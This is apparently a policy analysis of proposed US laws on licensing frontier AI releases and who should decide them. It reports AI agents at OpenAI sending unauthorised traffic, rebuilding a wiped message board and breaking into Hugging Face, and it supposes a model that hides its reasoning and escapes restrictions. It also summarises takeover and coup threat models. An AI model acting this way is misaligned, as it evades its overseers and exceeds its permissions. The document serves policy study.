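Of the three bills Hashim and colleagues compare, only the SAFE AI Act deals with how fast models improve. It would let CAISI require companies to set limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people.

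Inputs such as computing power would be much easier to limit than capabilities, because an inspector can count chips and the hours they run. Capability growth shows up only in tests, and more than once models have improved faster than UK AISI estimated. A company that breached a capability limit could fairly say it hadn't known until it saw the results. But a limit on computing power would miss progress from better methods, which let a developer do more with the same chips.

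Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it became law. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency halting orders, which would give the public some protection in the meantime. Hashim and colleagues still consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. But agencies need time to hire evaluators and write standards, and a rushed standard could be worse than having none for a while.

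### Deadlines, late agencies and appeals

The American AI Security Act gives the NSA 30 days to review a model and lets it take another 30. The agency can extend only once, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the government doesn't finish in time, the company may deploy the model. The bill thus follows the drug-trial rule, which treats a lack of response as approval.

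This protects companies from an agency that delays its decision, but it also makes the safeguard weakest when the NSA is busiest. OpenAI released major models to the public on 9 July, 3 September and 17 November 2026, about 65 days apart on average. If all five leading American developers kept up that pace and every review took the full 60 days, the NSA would have four or five models under review at any moment, not counting modified versions. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly says that a gate run by CAISI would bind only in proportion to the agency's capacity.

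A hard deadline could also lead officials to recommend sweeping changes on the last day because they had no time left to find out which ones mattered. The company would have its answer within 60 days but might need months to make the changes. Congress could reduce both problems by letting a judge grant a short extension if officials showed what they still had to test.

Companies could probably challenge a refusal in court even if a bill didn't mention appeals. A formal refusal changes what a company may lawfully do, so courts could normally review it, unlike a phone call or most export-control orders. But a company contesting an NSA finding might have to argue about classified tests that its engineers couldn't see, and judges tend to defer to agencies on technical predictions.

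According to the amuse on X newsletter, the July FRONTIER Act would let a company ask for administrative review of emergency restrictions but would limit courts' power to review provisional orders, except on constitutional claims. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "due process" under the SAFE AI Act.

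The constitutional claims could matter a great deal if courts come to treat a model as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made cinemas submit films to a censorship board. It held that such a board must decide within a brief, fixed period, and must itself go to court to keep a film off the screen. A licence that let officials wait indefinitely would be vulnerable under that rule. The American AI Security Act's deadline would help it meet the rule, but the NSA wouldn't have to go to court to enforce its recommendations.

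### What a wait of 30 or 60 days costs

Anthropic said in June 2026 that the length of task a model can do was doubling about every four months. At that rate, that length grows by about 19% in 30 days and 41% in 60.

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March that can do tasks a skilled person needs ten hours to complete. If the trend holds, the best models will manage tasks of nearly 12 hours by 31 March and a little over 14 hours by 30 April. After a full 60-day review, the public would therefore get the model when developers are already working with ones that can do 14-hour tasks.

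If every model waits 60 days, the public is always 60 days behind, but task length still grows eightfold in a year. The delays would accumulate only if developers had to stop training the next model while they waited, which the American AI Security Act doesn't require. A developer could also submit a model before finishing its own tests, so that part of the wait overlapped with them.

The percentages also don't measure the harm from a delay. A model that can handle tasks 41% longer isn't 41% more useful to a hospital or an accountant, and a model doesn't get worse while it is under review. The harm is the loss of whatever people would have done with the model in those two months. That loss is small for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, because last month's model is still available. It could be large for a company that maintains hospital software if the law counted giving a model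 to trusted partners as a release, because the company would have to wait two months for a tool that could find flaws in its software.

A developer that waits while a rival doesn't could lose customers to a visibly better product, so a rule that covers every leading company would put each at less of a disadvantage than waiting voluntarily. Foreign rivals are harder to include in such a rule. UK AISI estimated that Chinese open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking, so a 60-day wait would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead in publicly available models. But American developers would still have their newest models internally, and Chinese developers who learn by querying American models would also have to wait for the new ones.

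The same calculation is also an argument against slow legislation. If the trend held, the length of tasks that models can do would double four and a half times, to about 23 times as long, in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect.

Delay also gives maintainers time to repair flaws, a benefit that the growth figures leave out. They can repair only the flaws they know about, so the 60 days would protect people best if the NSA told maintainers which flaws the model found during testing.

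### What the companies and their critics want

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers most affected by the government's actions in June, both now ask for legislation. Anthropic's June framework calls for a legal power to block dangerous deployments, and in October Politico published a draft bill the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story, the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

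The draft relies on outside evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk to it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Commerce would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could do so. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that Anthropic's June framework would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Because meeting either threshold is enough, the framework would cover well-funded newcomers that the July FRONTIER Act leaves out of its top group.

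Commerce couldn't have shut down Fable 5 with a letter under these rules. It would have had to persuade a judge that Amazon's finding pointed to an imminent disaster, and the public evidence suggests it would have failed. Anthropic's draft would protect the company from a repeat of June, but Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would also make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. He is probably right about the most urgent cases, because an export-control letter can take effect within hours, while a judge needs evidence and at least a short hearing.

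Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whose comments appear in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, was less critical. He called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rule-making and emergency shutdowns, but said a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse those powers most easily. He also preferred Anthropic's provisions on what auditors may see. The blogger thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than enforcement against everyone.

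Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more in an essay on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he wants companies to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally. He also wants independent testing, backed by a government power to block unsafe models, and wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. He suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

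Gottheimer's review before release would delay customers' access but not the company's own research, which Amodei's wait would delay. Amodei's wait could therefore slow the growth rate, if models now do enough of that research for their absence to matter. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, and that a full halt was "both infeasible and undesirable".

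OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. It also supports the FRONTIER Act that Obernolte and Trahan introduced, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The bill leaves most release decisions with the developer, so supporting it is fairly comfortable for OpenAI. Bogen, who leads AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, says outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools to back them up.

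Some opponents think the milder bills already go too far. NetChoice, a lobby group for technology companies, said that the audits in the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act could put developers' trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trump wrote in September that strong regulation would drive the companies asking for it into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush. The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, but the companies with the most secrets to protect have already agreed to give outsiders access.

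Other lawmakers want a ban or much tighter control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to outlaw "superintelligence" permanently, so no agency could approve it. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require every AI company to hold a public charter and get federal approval before releasing a high-risk system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). She hasn't introduced her framework as a bill, and it doesn't define an AI company.

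### State laws

None of the three main state laws requires approval before release. California's act makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar transparency rules, and Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. The Illinois audits check whether a company follows its own safety policy. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law, while a lobbying network backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. The July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override at least some of these laws, but the revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE would leave stronger state rules in place.

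California may soon go further. Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended letting the state order a model's shutdown in an emergency and limit how much computing power a company devotes to having AI do AI research, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to continue the work. The plan, as Wiblin describes it, relies on outside evaluators and emergency orders, so a company could still launch a model in California without prior approval.

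## Who should have the last word on a release

Legislators who write licensing bills have to decide who prevails when a developer and the government disagree about a release. This involves two separate powers, one to stop a release and one to force it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the first against Anthropic. In February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened something close to the second by raising the possibility of compelling the company to supply Claude without its restrictions.

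*Who Can Say No?* distinguishes the ability to build a model from the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. At present, companies build models and decide when to release them, outside evaluators can examine models and warn of risks, and governments can regulate only within their borders. Some people would give the last word to the state, some would leave it with the developer, and others think neither should have it alone.

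### The case for the state

The argument for state authority has four premises. Its supporters often leave the last one unstated, though the conclusion depends on it.

1. A release can seriously harm people who never agreed to it.
2. The developer gains by releasing, so it will tend to underrate the danger.
3. Officials have secret information about threats, and they answer to voters.
4. Officials can judge a model well enough to decide.

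The point about harm to outsiders is the easiest to accept. An attacker can use a model to cripple a hospital that never bought it. Courts can make a company pay for ordinary damage, but no company could pay for a pandemic. But blocking a release can also harm outsiders. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, June) that defenders benefit from frontier models only if many people can use them. He also thought Anthropic could have improved Fable 5's filters quickly by watching large-scale use. The risk to outsiders therefore gives officials a reason to weigh the harm from releasing a model against the harm from blocking it, but no general reason to block.

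Developers gain by releasing. Ball points out that they recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. He was arguing against government delays, but his point also explains why a developer might talk itself out of a delay it ought to make. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. Companies do sometimes hold back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra. But those decisions depended on a few executives, and their successors may choose differently.

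Secret information is a weaker reason for state control, because officials can often, though not always, pass a warning to the company and let it act. Foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at the leading developers, according to Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, and most of them couldn't see classified material. A few cleared executives might have to decide without being able to tell their own engineers why.

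Voters are also a weak check on a particular release. Americans choose a president once every four years, on many issues at once. They can't judge decisions made under a framework they haven't seen, and Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the administration still hadn't published it. People outside the United States also lost access to Fable 5 in June, and they have no vote.

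#### Whether officials can judge

In June Ball wrote that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had experience of frontier AI, and that even officials didn't know what a company had to do to satisfy them. He expected them to refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard. He was wrong, as GPT-5.6 was released to the public on 9 July, and he had an interest in the outcome because he was about to join OpenAI. But his point about competence still holds. If officials have no standard, we can learn little about a model's safety from either their consent or their refusal.

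Officials can judge a release without knowing the model better than its makers do, because they can make the company prove its case, and finding flaws in that case is easier than writing it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a system based on the agencies that approve aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. Before development began, a developer would have to present a safety case, an organised argument with evidence that the model would be safe enough to release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that regulators who found the evidence weak could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

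Dario Amodei also takes aviation as his model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But aircraft inspectors know how metal fails and have decades of crash reports, while nobody understands nearly as well why an AI model misbehaves. Ball objects that a general-purpose technology poses too many kinds of risk for one licensing body to handle. Congress could largely answer that objection by limiting the licence to a few dangers, such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. That wouldn't address his other worry, that the industry and its opponents would both put political pressure on the licensing body.

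The American government can probably judge hacking ability reasonably well, since the NSA knows the subject. It is much more doubtful that the government can judge biological risks or misbehaving agents, because its civilian testers have little money and have lost several directors. Britain built a respected testing institute in about three years, so the United States could do the same if Congress paid for it. If Congress gave officials a veto without paying for testers, it would be relying on expertise that it had chosen not to fund.

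### The case for the developer

Supporters of developer control make three claims:

1. The developer knows the model better than anyone outside does.
2. The developer can act within hours.
3. Leaving the decision to companies keeps political favour out of it.

The developer usually knows the model best, but it can still know too little. *Who Can Say No?* reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. When OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

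*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) accepts that a developer's controls can stop a dangerous ability before it spreads, but adds that the developer doesn't always know the local regulations, contracts or approval procedures that apply to a customer. A national regulator usually doesn't know them either, so this is a reason to leave some decisions to the organisations that use the model.

A developer can stop a model quickly, which is a good reason for it to have the power to do so. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within five hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter, and it could have done so on its own initiative. Speed has little to do with who should decide to launch a model, because a launch can usually wait a week.

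#### Political favour

The most serious reason to keep officials out is the fear of political favouritism. Neil Chilson, an AI policy specialist quoted in the blogger Zvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, warned that arbitrary, informal decisions can be even worse than formal regulation because they favour people with connections. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish developers has few clear limits. The Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic, which one federal judge found to be retaliation, shows that this worry is realistic.

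But company control didn't keep politics out of the decision in June. OpenAI had the legal right to release GPT-5.6 and still limited the launch because officials asked it to. When no law covers such a request, the company has to guess how the government would react to a refusal. Under a clear statute, its lawyers could reply that the official lacks the power to ask. The fear of favouritism is therefore a better argument for a law with narrow, explicit powers than for no law.

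Companies have favourites and interests of their own. When Amodei asked in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public while it called for a slower pace.

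#### What staff doubts show

Employees' own doubts weaken the argument that developers should decide on a release because they know the model best. By that reasoning, the engineers and safety researchers have the best claim to decide, yet the executives make the decision. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to *Who Can Say No?*. He also said that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly doubted that their strongest unreleased models could be safe to release.

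A company could partly repair this by giving its staff real power to stop a launch. *Who Can Say No?* gives the example of Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to halt the line and nobody may punish them for it. The paper proposes that companies record who challenged a decision before it was made and how the company answered. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public version would omit the challengers' names.

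Few executives now defend complete company control. Amodei wrote on 30 November that big technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Fewer people support his proposals than share that view. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

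### The case against either holding it alone

People who distrust both sides worry less about one bad launch than about who ends up with the strongest models. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Exclusive use of the strongest models can give someone power that others can't resist.
2. Nobody should hold such power unchecked, however good their intentions.
3. Whoever alone decides on releases can keep the strongest models from everyone else.

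Several papers discuss how the power would arise. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how someone with primary control of a very advanced system could carry out a coup. They might build hidden loyalties into the system, hack into automated military systems, develop weapons in secret or disable defences before anyone could organise resistance.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower process. Governments depend on police officers and soldiers, who come from the population and can refuse orders. If AI systems did most police and military work, a government would have less reason to fear refusal and might be able to predict and shut down protests.

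*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if American actors alone controlled a superintelligent system, liberal democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people.

Companies could gain such power too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a country or company at the frontier might turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, for example by securing scarce minerals or the best sites for power plants before others saw their value. A government that relied on one company's model for its defence would also struggle to discipline that company.

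These papers describe systems well beyond any model that governments tested in 2026, so their arguments concern a danger that may be approaching. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious. It argues that concentrated influence alone doesn't establish catastrophe, and that anyone predicting one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. It also argues that spreading powerful models widely isn't automatically safe.

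The claim that control over releases leads to exclusive use needs the most care. Under the June order, the government gets a model for up to 30 days, but the company keeps it throughout, so neither has sole use. Before that, the company usually has the model to itself for more than 30 days, starting the day training ends. For now, this makes the developer's head start a more regular source of concentrated power than the government's early access. But Commerce switched off the company's best product with a letter, and the company has no police or army.

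A strict veto can further concentrate access to frontier models. If officials block a model, only the company that built it, and perhaps the agency that tested it, can use it. A commentator quoted in Zvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* predicted in June that the gap between public and internal models would widen steadily. Ball thinks bad outcomes are much more likely if only a few powerful groups have access, and calls such limited access inconsistent with a democratic republic.

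An advocate of divided power therefore has to consider more than releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that rules cover large developers rather than particular models. Ball adds that a model's weights may one day change weekly or even hourly, which would leave no single release to approve.

### Courts, Congress, testers and agencies

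Dividing power helps only if those who share it can disagree. If a company earns billions from the Pentagon and the Pentagon wants its models, the two may too easily agree to things that harm everyone else. The usual remedies all bring in another party, and each has a weakness.

Courts are the most independent of the president, but they are slow. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic won its first ruling 17 days after it sued, which is quick for a federal case. The public went without Fable 5 for 19 days, so even a ruling at that speed would have come too late to matter much. Courts would need a special procedure with a deadline of a few days and a standard for judges to apply.

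Only Congress can set a standard that binds presidents. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for a law that would constrain both this administration and the next. Congress is much too slow to rule on individual models, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions in general as very slow. But Congress has to write the standard only once and can update it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends expiry dates for any decision-making authority that people hand to AI systems. Congress could also put an expiry date on officials' power to block releases, so that it would have to review how they had used it.

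Independent testers could give a judge or an agency facts that neither side controls. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money, but they do depend on the Defence Department's, which is awkward when the department is in a dispute with the developer. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, prefers private certifiers that the government authorises and oversees. Developers that chose to be certified would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse.

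Private certifiers could pay engineers more than an agency can, and foreign governments might trust them more. Ball concedes that at first the certifiers would mostly check whether a company follows its own safety plan. If there were several, a developer could look for the most lenient. An authority that inspected the certifiers' work and removed the careless ones would reduce that problem.

Publishing the criteria is the easiest remedy. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations, the law firm Steptoe noted that there was no application process for joining them. Officials can revise a published standard as easily as a secret one, which answers the objection that standards for frontier models soon go out of date. Ball himself thought that one written in June might be irrelevant by September.

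Involving several agencies makes it more likely that someone will notice a mistake, but it does little to prevent political favouritism, because the agencies all answer to the same president. Using several agencies works better if one writes the standard and another applies it, since the second can't quietly change the standard to fit a particular company.

#### Accountability and due process

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a test of accountability. Any claim that someone is in control must include a named decision-maker, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested. The June order does fairly well. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it on 12 June and it plainly worked, but he gave no measurable condition for lifting it.

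Due process generally means that the people a decision affects get notice and reasons, a chance to reply, and a neutral person to hear the dispute. The June order did badly by this standard, since Anthropic says it had 90 minutes and no details. The order ended no more openly, and SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* objects that Commerce and Anthropic negotiated Fable 5's new filters privately, with no published standard and no way for anyone to seek a review.

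Accountability can also make officials too cautious. The public will blame an official who lets through a model that causes a disaster, but hardly anyone notices a useful model that was never released. *Who Can Say No?* recommends judging whether a decision was reasonable at the time, and mentions the surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Anyone reviewing a government veto should therefore also consider what was lost by blocking the model.

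### What a few months would buy

One objection to the whole dispute is that controlling releases gains little time, because open-weight models soon catch up and nobody can recall them. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap on its combined index of abilities was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

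Newer figures are somewhat larger than UK AISI's July estimate of 4 to 7 months. On 16 October, when the Chinese model GLM-5.3 led the open-weight field, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months. The two estimates measure different things, so they don't show that the gap is growing. UK AISI's estimate combined two results for GLM-5.2, a lag of about four months on narrow hacking tasks and about seven on longer simulated attacks. The longer lag is probably the better guide to real attacks. On 19 November the blogger Zvi noted that no open-weight model had yet matched Fable, more than five months after Fable 5 came out.

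Test scores may also understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) reports that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. But an attacker can strip the safeguards from an open model, so it may be more useful for crime than a better hosted model that refuses to help. Blocking a well-guarded hosted model therefore hinders criminals less than the lag suggests, because they couldn't have used its most dangerous abilities anyway.

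About six months is enough for some purposes and not for others.

| Purpose | Would about six months be enough? |
|---|---|
| Finishing tests of a model's safeguards | Yes, since this usually takes weeks |
| Repairing known flaws in software that updates itself | Mostly, if users get the update before attackers can study it |
| Building a new government test | Barely, since Britain's hardest hacking range took five months |
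| Protecting hospitals and utilities that run old equipment | Only partly, since replacing the equipment can take years |
| Passing a law | Probably not, since the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, hadn't passed by early December |

Publishing a security fix can help attackers. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet sent them to users. Maintainers would waste part of a head start if they published each fix well before users could install it. Slow organisations are at the greatest disadvantage. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* observes that a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

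A delay before each release would give defenders a few months' lead every time. That permanent lead would be worth having if they used it, even though no veto can keep an ability from the world for long.

The lag also weakens the argument about concentrated power, because a government or company with sole use of a model would have only a few months before others had something similar. Open models can already help people defend themselves, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke in. A short lead could still be decisive if models improve fast enough. Anthropic reported in June that the length of task a model can do was doubling every four months, and at that rate it grows almost threefold in six months.

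### A government that blocks a model on thin evidence

Suppose officials get a single report that a popular model's safeguards have failed, and they order the company to shut the model down. The company replies that weaker models can do the same things. This resembles the Fable 5 case.

A supporter of state authority can defend the order on the first day, because outsiders might be in danger and the company has a reason to play down the report. The defence weakens over time, because it assumes that officials can judge the model, and they should be able to show this by producing evidence. A simple calculation with invented figures shows how a reasonable order can become unreasonable.

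Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that the failure is serious, and that a serious failure would cause $1 billion of damage a day. The expected damage is then $50 million a day, so they should order a shutdown if it costs $20 million a day. Suppose they then spend a week running tests that would detect a serious failure four times out of five and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the chance of a serious failure falls to about 1%, and the expected damage to about $10 million a day. This is less than the cost of the shutdown, so they should let the model return even though nobody has proved it safe.

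Supporters of developer control would let the company decide from the start, because it can compare its model with others within hours. But if the company is wrong, people outside it are harmed. People who oppose sole control by either side would allow a short shutdown that ends automatically unless a judge or another neutral body extends it. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices fall by an amount fixed in advance, so nobody has to set the rule during a panic. Of the three positions, this one copes best with thin evidence, because officials can shut a model down on suspicion but need more than that to keep it offline.

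### A government that wants a model its makers think unsafe

Suppose the defence department demands a new model for military operations, and the developer refuses because the model hid its reasoning and broke out of its restrictions in tests. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was milder, since Anthropic was already supplying Claude and refused only two uses.

The department knows about threats that the company doesn't, which seems to support giving it the decision. But supporters of state authority also distrust developers because developers gain by releasing models. Here the developer loses money by refusing, which makes its warning more believable than an assurance that a model is safe, and the department gains from the release. Anyone who wants the decision kept away from the side that profits should oppose the department in this case.

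The argument for developer control is strongest in this case, at least when the objection is technical. If the engineers think the model will behave unpredictably, officials have little basis for overruling them. But if the company thinks the model would work and disapproves of a lawful use, its knowledge of the model is irrelevant, and an elected government has the better claim to decide what its army does. Even then, the government's authority over the army doesn't entitle it to make a private company supply a particular model, and it can buy from someone else.

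This case should most worry those who fear concentrated power, because the government would have sole use of a powerful model with weakened restraints. A company that can refuse checks the state much as soldiers who can refuse an order do, but less reliably, because a company is easier to buy, replace or threaten than a whole army.

The exception is an emergency in which the disputed model is the only one that could stop an attack already under way. An absolute right to refuse would then leave the public undefended because of a private company's judgement. Congress could pass a law in advance letting a court order the company to supply the model for a fixed period, after an independent tester had reported on the danger. The government could use it only against the attack and would have to pay for any damage the model caused.
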